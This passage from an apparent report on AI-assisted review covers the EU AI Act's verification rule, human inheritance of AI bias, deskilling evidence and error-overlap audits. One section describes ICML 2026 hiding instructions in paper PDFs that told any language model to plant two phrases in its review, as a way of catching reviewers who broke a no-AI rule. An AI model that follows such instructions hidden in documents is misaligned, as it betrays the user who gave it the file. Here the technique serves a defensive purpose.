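Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act addresses errors like this one. It applies to high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by searching a database for a face from a street camera. It does not apply to systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a device, because the Act's high-risk category for remote identification excludes them (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An organisation may not act on such a remote identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second verifier in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Other high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives benefits, require human oversight but no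 second verifier.

This is a form of the both-tracks rule, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the case never reaches the verifiers.

The rule reduces false alarms more if the verifiers' errors are independent, but the article does little to ensure that they are. "Separately" presumably means each person must do their own check. But the article does not require the organisation to hide the first verifier's conclusion from the second, and both start from the candidate the system picked. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. The FBI's examiners might well have satisfied the rule, since at least two trained people compared the prints and confirmed the match.

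Suppose a system proposes 1,000 wrong identifications and two verifiers each mistakenly confirm 5% of them. If their errors are independent, two or three innocent people are wrongly identified. If the second verifier always agrees with the first, 50 are, the same as with one verifier. An organisation that wants the lower number has to add its own precautions, such as withholding the first verdict from the second verifier and mixing in wrong candidates.

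The requirement is also not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (CMS, *Guide on AI Omnibus*, 2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this category of high-risk system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

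### A ban on AI at ICML 2026

The 2026 ICML conference, which received 24,661 papers, is the best available test of whether reviewers follow a no-AI rule. It ran two review policies at the same time. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML did not impose the ban on reviewers who had strongly preferred the permissive policy.

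To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF where a person would not see them. The instructions told any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers who had to review in order to have their own work considered.

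The organisers acknowledge that the method is easy to evade. It catches people who upload the file and paste the answer into their review, but misses anyone who rewrites the answer. Reviewers also knew about the method for almost the whole review period. The count of 795 reviews is therefore a lower bound, and other evidence in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the true number is much higher.

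| Evidence of AI use | Reviewers under the ban | Reviewers allowed some AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using AI in an anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that a text detector did not classify as human-written (randomly assigned reviewers) | 52% | 65% |

The hidden phrases appeared in only 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, although nine in ten surveyed reviewers there said they had used AI. The detector probably overcounts, because such tools often classify a person's own text as machine-written if AI has polished it. The survey figure seems the most plausible of the three for the ban, but only a small fraction of reviewers answered, the most conscientious ones were overrepresented, and the researchers excluded those whom the conference had already caught.

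Suppose the same thing happened at the invented agency, and 22.5% of its supposedly unassisted reviews involved AI. At worst, those reviews would catch nothing that the AI-assisted track misses. The unassisted track would then catch about 36 of the 60 filings instead of 46, and the agency would not know why.

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Nearly a tenth of the surveyed reviewers were unsure which policy had applied to them, though the survey took place two months after the review period. An agency can address each of these causes. It also has more control than a conference over where people work and which devices they use, but its staff may be less willing to comply if they did not volunteer for the unassisted track.

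ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, it moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. Papers under the ban had an acceptance rate of 27.0% and an average score of 3.31 out of 6, compared with 26.5% and 3.32 under the permissive policy. To compare reviewers, ICML used 940 papers that had reviews from people randomly assigned to each policy, and the average scores differed by 0.002 points.

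The two groups could have similar averages and still make different errors, and there was no reference standard for which papers deserved acceptance. The contrast between the policies was also weaker than it looks, because many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, those under the permissive policy were not supposed to use it for judging, and papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were under the ban. The 940 papers could still help answer the question about overlap. If two reviewers under the same policy agree more closely than two under different policies, that would suggest AI use affects which papers they judge alike.

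Even a reviewer who obeys the ban can encounter AI output later. Reviewers discuss papers after writing their reviews, and ICML did not tell them which policy their colleagues were following, so someone who had avoided AI could be persuaded by an argument that came from it. An agency should count only the verdict that a reviewer files before any discussion.

The people who combine the reviews need rules as well. ICML gave its area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend a decision on each paper, no specific guidance on AI. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used AI, and nearly half of those who described their use had it synthesise the reviews. If an AI summary leaves out the one objection that an unassisted reviewer raised, the agency loses the benefit of the second track. Whoever makes the final decision should read the unassisted verdict in the reviewer's own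 words.

Some organisers are trying supervised use instead of a ban. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, planned an experiment to log consenting reviewers' full exchanges with a language model. An agency could use similar logs to identify which reviews involved AI and move them to the AI-assisted track. But the logs would cover only the tool that the agency provides, so a reviewer could still use a different one on a phone. When an agency discovers covert use, it should remove the verdict from the unassisted record and give the case to a reviewer who has not seen it.

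## Judging whether reviewers trained alongside AI still count as independent

A reviewer who handles a case without AI output can still repeat the AI's mistakes if they learned them in training or earlier work. Locked verdicts and original documents protect the current case, but they cannot undo what the reviewer has already learned. An agency faces this problem as soon as it moves someone from the AI-assisted track to the unassisted one, or trains new staff on files that an AI has marked.

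### Skill loss and inherited error

Working with AI can harm the unassisted track in two ways. With *skill loss*, reviewers get out of practice and miss more defects of any kind. With *inherited error*, they adopt the AI's own mistakes, such as accepting a certain type of forged receipt, and so miss more of the same filings the AI misses. Only inherited error is contamination, because skill loss doesn't make reviewers' errors resemble the AI's.

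Two hypothetical cases at the invented agency, with its 800 ordinary and 200 hard filings, show how different the consequences are. In the first, its unassisted reviewers lose skill and miss a fifth more filings in both classes. In the second, the agency trains them on AI output, and their miss rate on ordinary filings falls from 5% to 3%. They still miss 30% of the hard filings, but these now include 80% of the ones that the AI-assisted track misses and only 16% of the others.

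| Per 1,000 defective filings | Before | After skill loss | After training on AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted track misses | 100 | 120 | 84 |
| Shared misses | 14 | 17 | 36 |
| – from the product of the miss rates | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| – from shared difficulty | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| – from contamination | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| AI-assisted misses that the unassisted track catches | 46 | 43 | 24 |
| Overlap ratio | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.1 |

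The 36 shared misses after training consist of 80% of the 44 hard filings that the AI-assisted track misses (35.2) and 3% of the 16 ordinary ones (0.5). They make up 3.6% of all defective filings, up from 1.4%. Multiplying the two tracks' miss rates, 6% and 8.4%, gives 0.5 points of that 3.6%, and shared difficulty adds 0.9. The other 2.2 points are contamination, because in this example the two tracks' misses were independent within each class before the training.

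The trained reviewers are more accurate than before but a much worse check on the AI. An agency that monitored only their miss rate would consider the training a success, which it is for some purposes. When the AI is down, the reviewers find 916 of the 1,000 defective filings instead of 900. If the agency acts only when both tracks flag a filing, its misses fall from 146 to 108. But if it acts when either track flags one, its misses rise from 14 to 36.

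### Repeating an AI's mistakes after it has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested directly whether people repeat an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants classified invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, as diseased or healthy according to which colour was more common. In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI, while 99 others classified the same samples alone. The recommendations were always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for all others. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without any AI.

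In this last round, the people who had used the AI misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for the others. On the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells, the AI's users misclassified 2% and the others 3%. The AI's users had therefore picked up one particular mistake rather than become worse at the task in general. In the third experiment, half of the participants worked with the AI first and then without it, and the other half did the reverse. Those who had just stopped using the AI misclassified 33% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 7% for those who had not yet used it.

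The mistake also spread to samples on which the AI had never given advice, including some with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither answer was correct. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these evenly split samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for the other group. Knowing that the AI makes mistakes is probably not enough protection, since 58% of its users in that experiment said they had noticed errors.

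An explicit warning may help. In the third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 243 people did a similar task. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the samples of the type it got wrong. Those who had first read that AI can be biased and make errors misclassified 15%, and people who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. The warned group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so it is unclear how much of the effect the warning removed.

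All of these participants were students or online volunteers doing an easy task, and the simulated AI made the same mistake every time. Professionals may resist an AI's errors better, but they also have years in which to absorb subtler ones. Vicente and Matute mention one case from practice, described by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions, apparently because they had intuitively worked out its criteria.

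The experiments also suggest that the invented agency's 80% is somewhat high. In the 2023 experiments, exposure raised the error rate on the AI's mistakes by 13 and 26 percentage points, whereas the example assumes a rise of 50. With those smaller rises, and everything else the same, the trained reviewers would catch 41 or 35 of the AI-assisted track's 60 misses, still fewer than the 46 they caught before the training.

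Reviewers who record a verdict before seeing the AI's answer can still inherit its bias from earlier cases. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 50 people judge whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants gave their own answer, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. Half of the groups were more sad, but the AI gave that answer for about 65% of them. Participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI. Once they were working with it, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first round and 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

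A reviewer who locks a verdict and then reads the AI's is therefore unassisted on that case, but has been exposed to the AI's judgment before starting the next one. Reviewers may not notice its influence. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving to the right. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. So an agency should not rely on asking its staff whether the AI has changed their judgment.

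### Colonoscopy after months with AI

The evidence on skill loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

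The centres' workload also rose over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said this could have lowered detection. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves note that detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they were initially highest, which may be regression to the mean.

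Later studies have not found a lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
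|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for the mix of patients, the researchers found no significant difference between either group's rate before AI and its rate after. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill without it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last period.

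*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors. In procedures without AI, doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some skill loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. That is plausible, but the doctors in the three-year study also did procedures both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Lasting skill loss is unproven, and the evidence for even a temporary loss comes largely from one study with serious confounders.

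None of these studies recorded which growths the AI would have missed, so their results cannot separate skill loss from inherited error. Two letters about the Polish study suggest how AI use might produce either. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically, and so risk missing what the AI does not mark. If doctors kept this habit when working without AI, their errors might resemble inherited ones.

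The other letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), describes "skill reallocation", in which people practise less at whatever a tool does reliably and give their attention to other parts of the job. At an agency, reviewers might get worse at finding the defects that the AI finds easily. This would do little harm to the check, because the AI-assisted track would catch those defects anyway, but it would weaken the fallback.

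### What reviewers can gain from AI

Working with AI can also improve people's unaided judgment. In Glickman and Sharot's task with moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors with conventional training. Their retrospective study covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence.

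Even when training on AI output works perfectly, it mostly benefits the fallback. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers learn only what the AI does well. They now miss 3% of ordinary filings and 16% of the hard filings that the AI-assisted track catches, but still miss 30% of the hard filings that it misses. Their total misses fall from 100 to 62, but shared misses fall only from 14.0 to 13.7. Training on AI output best teaches people to find the defects that the AI itself finds, and the AI-assisted track already catches most of those.

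The overlap ratio in this case would rise from 2.3 to 3.7, even though the check is no worse. To catch more of the AI-assisted track's misses, the reviewers have to learn something the AI has not learned, for example by studying frauds that investigators uncovered after the AI had passed the filing.

### An AI trained on the reviewers' own verdicts

Reviewers can also influence the AI, which is how the AI in the face experiment acquired its bias. Glickman and Sharot first had 50 other people classify 100 groups of faces each, and they answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer for 65% of new groups. When another set of people studied the first 50 people's answers and then classified new faces, they answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first 50.

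The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If individual answers are hard to predict, a model can improve its predictions by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, both with 53% "more sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but the network classified every group as "more sad" when they were random.

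Something similar could happen with an agency's past decisions. Suppose 60% of reviewers pass a certain kind of defective filing and 40% flag it. A model trained on their verdicts may learn to pass all such filings. An unassisted reviewer still has a 60% chance of passing one, so the two tracks share many misses even though that reviewer has never used the AI. If the agency then trains new reviewers on the model's output, their chance of passing such a filing may rise above 60%.

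The agency can reduce this overlap by training the AI on outcomes that investigators have confirmed instead of on reviewers' verdicts. It should at least keep the unassisted track's verdicts out of the training data. Using confirmed outcomes only partly solves the problem, because nobody investigates most of the filings that reviewers pass, so flawed filings that reviewers missed will still be labeled as sound in the data.

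### Comparing exposed and never-exposed reviewers

Reviewers lose independence gradually, with no clear cutoff. In the face experiment, people's judgments drifted a little further with each round. Reviewers aren't fully independent to begin with either, because some cases are hard for both people and AI. An agency can measure how far exposure to the AI has moved its reviewers towards the AI's mistakes.

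To do this, it gives the same defective filings to reviewers who have worked with the AI and to reviewers who never have, with no AI available to either group. Some should be filings that the AI misses and others filings of similar difficulty that it catches. Then

inherited error = (*E*₁ − *N*₁) − (*E*₂ − *N*₂),

where *E* and *N* are the miss rates of exposed and never-exposed reviewers, 1 marks the filings that the AI misses and 2 the filings that it catches. The second bracket removes any general difference in skill between the groups. In the tissue experiments, the mirror-image samples can play the part of the filings that the AI catches.

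| | AI wrong: exposed | AI wrong: never exposed | AI right: exposed | AI right: never exposed | Inherited error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute (2023), second experiment | 18% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 14 |
| Vicente and Matute (2023), third experiment | 33% | 7% | 1% | 4% | 29 |
| Vicente and Matute (2026), no warning | 24% | 6% | 6% | 13% | 25 |
| Vicente and Matute (2026), warning | 15% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 14 |
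| Invented agency, hard filings | 80% | 30% | 16% | 30% | 64 |

In the 2026 experiment, the never-exposed group did unusually badly on the samples that the AI got right, and the researchers could not fully explain why. This poor performance raises the two 2026 figures by 7 and 5 points. A real agency's results will contain similar anomalies, and its smaller samples will make them harder to average out.

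The most informative filings are those that the AI misses but reviewers never exposed to it usually catch. Exposure cannot make much difference to filings that nearly everyone misses. The agency should use one set of never-exposed reviewers to pick the informative filings and a different set for the comparison. Otherwise some filings will qualify only because a reviewer happened to catch them. When the same reviewer misses some of them the second time, the never-exposed group will look worse than it did when the agency chose the filings.

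The two groups should also be alike in other ways, since reviewers who have used AI for years may be more senior or work in a busier office. The cleanest solution is to randomly assign new recruits to training with or without AI and test both groups before and after. If the agency has too few filings with known answers, it can add borderline ones and see whether reviewers exposed to AI lean towards its usual verdict, as people did with the evenly mixed tissue samples.

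A result near zero means only that exposure to this AI has added little overlap in errors. The test also cannot detect overlap that arises because the AI learned from the agency's reviewers, since the AI will then share errors with reviewers who were never exposed to it too.

### When no unexposed reviewers remain

Everyone at an agency may eventually have worked with AI, and even people outside it may be a doubtful comparison group. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews at two machine-learning conferences became harder to read after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, with longer sentences and more complex words, and names reviewers' use of language models as the likely cause. A change in style is not evidence of a change in judgment, and some of those reviewers probably had AI write or edit the text, but recent reviews by people are no longer a safe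 example of work without AI.

As a substitute, an agency can run its current AI on filings that reviewers decided before it had any AI, and compare the AI's misses with theirs. It can then give today's reviewers a sample of the same filings and check whether their misses match the AI's more closely than the earlier reviewers' did. The comparison is valid only if the old filings weren't in the AI's training data and today's reviewers don't know the outcomes. Changes in the rules or in common types of fraud since then could also distort the results.

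An update to the AI gives the agency another chance to test whether reviewers inherit its mistakes. If the new version makes a mistake that the old one did not, reviewers won't have learned it yet. The agency can test them on filings of that kind right away and again some months later, alongside a comparison group that doesn't use the new version. If misses rose only among those who use it, that would be good evidence that they inherited the mistake. The agency should correct the mistake in live cases as soon as it finds it, so the test works best with old or invented filings.

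If neither method is possible, the agency can compare reviewers who have used the AI heavily with those who have used it little. This will probably underestimate inherited error, since the light users may have picked up some of it too.

### Choosing a training regime

Training reviewers without AI is the surest way to avoid inherited error, and it preserves the comparison group that the test needs. However, these reviewers give up any accuracy they might gain from AI, and AI advice can still mislead them later. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment of 2023, people who had first classified 40 samples alone still got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong once the AI began to advise them. Reviewers who trained without AI therefore have to keep working without it to stay independent.

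Rotating staff between the tracks keeps more people in practice and makes separation less burdensome. But it also exposes everyone to AI, and the only group whose unaided performance seems to have fallen is the Polish doctors, who switched between days with and without AI. It is safer to rotate staff in one direction, with new staff starting on the unassisted track, moving to the AI-assisted track after a few years, and returning only if they pass the exposure test.

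A washout period, in which reviewers work without AI before they join the unassisted track, might restore their attention and habits. The Norwegian results are consistent with this. A washout seems much less likely to remove inherited error, because a person who has learned a wrong rule can go on applying it indefinitely. In the 2023 experiments, errors on the 40/60 samples roughly halved after the AI was removed in one case and did not fall significantly in the other. Both tests took place within minutes of the removal, and nobody seems to have measured how much error remains after weeks or months. Showing reviewers the AI's known mistakes, with the correct answers, would probably reduce inherited error more than waiting would.

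van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. This suits the fallback, whose staff need to keep their unaided skills but can share the AI's blind spots without much harm. An agency with enough people could therefore train the two groups differently, letting the large team that would take over in an outage learn from AI, with regular AI-off practice, and keeping a small team free of it to look for what the AI-assisted track misses.

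## Measuring shared errors when the right answers are known

An agency can measure how often its two tracks err together by giving both the same cases and comparing their verdicts with answers it trusts. Amoei and colleagues call this a paired-error audit and want hospitals to run one before they adopt a language model. Getting trustworthy answers and enough defective cases takes much longer than the arithmetic, which takes minutes.

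### The paired audit, step by step

1. Decide in advance what result would be unacceptable. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a pair that shares errors more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts, with a separate, stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

2. Draw cases at random within classes of difficulty and possible harm. Define the classes by features that the filings had before any AI processed them.

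3. Have both tracks review every case under normal working conditions, and lock each verdict before either track sees the other's. Shuffle the files separately for each reviewer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, recommend this because people may make more errors towards the end of a session. If everyone worked through the pile in the same order, tiredness alone would make their errors coincide.

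4. Establish the reference standard for every case, including those that both tracks passed. The people who do this should belong to neither track, see neither verdict and have better evidence than the reviewers had, such as records straight from the bank.

5. Sort the cases into four cells: both tracks right, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, and both wrong. Fill one table for defective cases and another for sound ones.

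6. Repeat the count within each class.

Amoei and colleagues describe a version in which an unaided clinician and a model working alone judge the same cases. They recommend a second round in which clinicians use the model, because the first round measures only how much the clinician and the model could help each other. An agency's audit likewise has to record the verdicts people reach with the AI, not the AI's own.

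The fourth step is the hardest, because an agency that investigates only flagged filings will never fill the cell for shared misses. Suppose the invented agency's 1,000 defective filings are mixed with 19,000 sound ones, and the tracks independently raise false alarms on 4% and 5% of the sound ones. Both tracks then pass about 17,300 sound filings, along with the 14 defective ones that both miss. Investigators who checked those filings at random would find one shared miss in about 1,240. Defective filings that earlier reviewers caught are easier to collect, but they leave out the kinds that reviewers tend to miss. Better sources are frauds exposed some other way, such as by a whistleblower, and errors that the agency plants itself.

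### Six measures from one table

The hypothetical audit from Amoei and colleagues covers 1,000 cases and has an overlap ratio of 2.1 and a phi of about 0.10. The counts include errors of any kind, not only misses.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

These counts yield six measures of overlap.

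| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value if errors were independent | Highest possible value here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio | 1.5% observed ÷ 0.71% expected | 2.1 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Phi | covariance ÷ product of standard deviations | 0.10 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Odds ratio | (845 × 15) ÷ (80 × 60) | 2.6 | 1 | no limit |
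| Yule's Q | (odds ratio − 1) ÷ (odds ratio + 1) | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| Loevinger's H | phi ÷ highest possible phi | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |

The errors might look almost unrelated by phi alone but closely linked by Q alone, mainly because the two measures reach their maximum under different conditions.

Phi cannot reach 1 here, because at least 20 of the clinician's 95 errors are the clinician's alone. If *a* is the higher error rate and *b* the lower,

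highest possible phi = √[*b*(1 − *a*) / *a*(1 − *b*)] = 0.88.

Q is 1 when the other party also makes every error the more accurate party makes, even if the other party makes many more. In the running example's worst case, Q is 1 while phi is only 0.76. As Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) point out in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Q is never closer to zero than phi, so it always makes the overlap look at least as large.

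Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, proves that phi and kappa, each divided by its own maximum, give the same number, Loevinger's H. When the track being checked has the lower error rate, H is the share of the catches expected from independent errors that is lost to overlap. If the errors were independent, the clinician would be right on about 68 of the model's 75 errors. The clinician is actually right on 60, so H is 0.12. For the invented agency with 14 shared misses, the unassisted track catches 46 filings instead of the expected 54, so H is 0.15.

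Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both judges are accurate. The clinician and the model are both right or both wrong on 86.0% of the cases, only slightly more than the 84.4% expected if their errors were independent. Geirhos and colleagues applied kappa to errors to compare people with image classifiers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model in which one judge copies the other's result on some share of cases and judges the rest independently. If both have the same error rate, kappa equals the share copied. With the slightly different rates here, the share is 9% or 11%, depending on who copies whom. Cases that are hard for both judges can produce the same kappa without any copying.

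The odds ratio compares the clinician's odds of being wrong when the model is wrong (15 to 60) with the odds when the model is right (80 to 845). It is the safest measure for a lopsided sample. If an audit included twice as many cases the model got wrong, the odds ratio would stay at 2.6, while phi would rise to 0.13 and the overlap ratio would fall slightly to 2.0.

Phi, kappa, Q and the odds ratio also treat shared success and shared failure alike, so swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout the table would not change them. The overlap ratio would change, from 2.1 for shared errors to 1.01 for shared successes. In Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments, measures that distinguish errors from successes, such as the rate of shared errors, followed the accuracy of a combined team slightly more closely than the others.

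For its own decisions, an agency will mostly need the number of shared misses and the overlap ratio. Phi and kappa are useful for comparison with published studies, but only where error rates are similar. *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* (2021) found that phi and the Jaccard coefficient (shared errors divided by the cases on which at least one party erred) correlated at 0.97 when both base rates were 10%, but at 0.77 when one was 10% and the other 50%. An agency should therefore publish all four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

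### How many cases an audit needs

Fifteen shared errors are few enough for chance to matter. Amoei and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% for the rate of shared errors, which corresponds to an overlap ratio between about 1.3 and 3.5. Even the low end exceeds their limit of 1.2, so this pair fails. Knight and Leveson's z-test also rejects independence (z = 3.0).

Passing the test is much harder. A pair passes only if the whole interval lies below the limit of 1.2, because Amoei and colleagues consider an audit too small to decide if its interval includes the limit. At the example's error rates, a pair with truly independent errors would share about seven errors in 1,000 cases, but it passes only if there are two or fewer shared errors in the audit. They calculate that such a pair passes 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. A smaller agency that adopted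 this limit could almost never approve a pair, however good.

A looser limit makes the audit practical. With the same error rates and 1,000 cases, an independent pair would pass about 43% of the time with a limit of 2 and about 97% of the time with a limit of 3. An audit of this size can therefore usually rule out a threefold overlap when the pair is independent, but it cannot distinguish a ratio of 1.0 from 1.2.

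For misses, the effective sample size is the number of defective cases. If 5% of filings are defective, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 defective filings, and even with an overlap ratio of 2.3, the invented agency would expect to find fewer than one shared miss. The next table gives the likely precision for larger samples.

| Defective filings audited | Shared misses expected if independent | Shared misses found if the ratio is 2.3 | 95% interval for the ratio |
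|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 7 | 1.1 to 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 14 | 1.4 to 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 70 | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| 20,000 | 120 | 280 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

These intervals are slightly too narrow because they are calculated as if each track's miss rate were known exactly. Klein and colleagues avoid this by bootstrapping. A computer draws cases from the audit at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the original size. It recalculates the measure, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When Klein and colleagues applied this method to a well-known comparison of people with 52 image models, they still found that people's errors resemble other people's more than they resemble a model's, but the human data were too sparse to separate models that ranked next to each other.

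As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 1,000 cases per judge and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Very accurate judges leave few errors to compare, and small samples then tend to understate kappa, because it is zero whenever one judge makes no errors. An agency can lower its reviewers' accuracy on the test by including a larger share of hard filings, then reweight the results to match its normal caseload.

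Serious harm requires a separate calculation. If about 1% of cases end in serious harm, an audit of 1,000 cases will include about ten of them. Amoei and colleagues regard ten cases as the minimum for noticing a problem, but that is far too few to estimate a rate.

### Failures too rare to test for

For very reliable systems, no feasible amount of testing can establish that errors are independent. Butler and Finelli (1991) made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They were writing about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the permitted failure rate may be one failure per billion hours or lower.

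Suppose several programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Now suppose they fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Someone who tested them for 100 years would still most likely see no shared failure and might conclude that the programs were independent.

Engineers can't use the programs' separate failure rates to calculate how often the programs fail together, so they have to measure shared failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, they would need to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when failures are frequent enough to observe, but Butler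 and Finelli conclude that experiments can never confirm it for ultra-reliable software.

Review tracks that miss 6% and 10% of defective cases are far from this region, so an agency can measure their overlap. But the argument does apply to rare classes within the caseload. If an audit includes 100 defective filings that could do serious harm, and at least one track catches each of them, the true rate of shared misses could still be as high as 3%, five times the 0.6% that independence predicts. Even with an overlap ratio of 2.3, about a quarter of such audits would find no shared misses.

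### Planted errors

An agency with too few confirmed defects can create some by altering sound filings. It then knows the right answers without an investigation and can choose how many cases of each kind to include.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI reviewing systems. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including statistical mistakes and unjustified causal claims. Models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made later versions harder by deleting information as well as altering it. The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

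All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask for that information, but none of the systems flagged that it was missing. This matters to agencies because they also need to catch omissions, such as a missing annex or an undeclared account.

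Litvak describes the models as only partly correlated, and pooling them did help. But based on the published scores, if the eleven systems on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, we would expect about 0.02 errors to escape all of them, and 7 did. Some of the eleven are versions of the same model, which accounts for part of the overlap, though the systems come from five providers.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the ones that didn't match a planted error were correct. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch all 100 planted errors, so an audit also needs unaltered filings. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included a clean copy of every paper and found that the reliability of an objection depended on its subject. In machine-learning papers, 67% of the capable systems' objections to the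 mathematics were false, compared with 3% of their objections on general issues.

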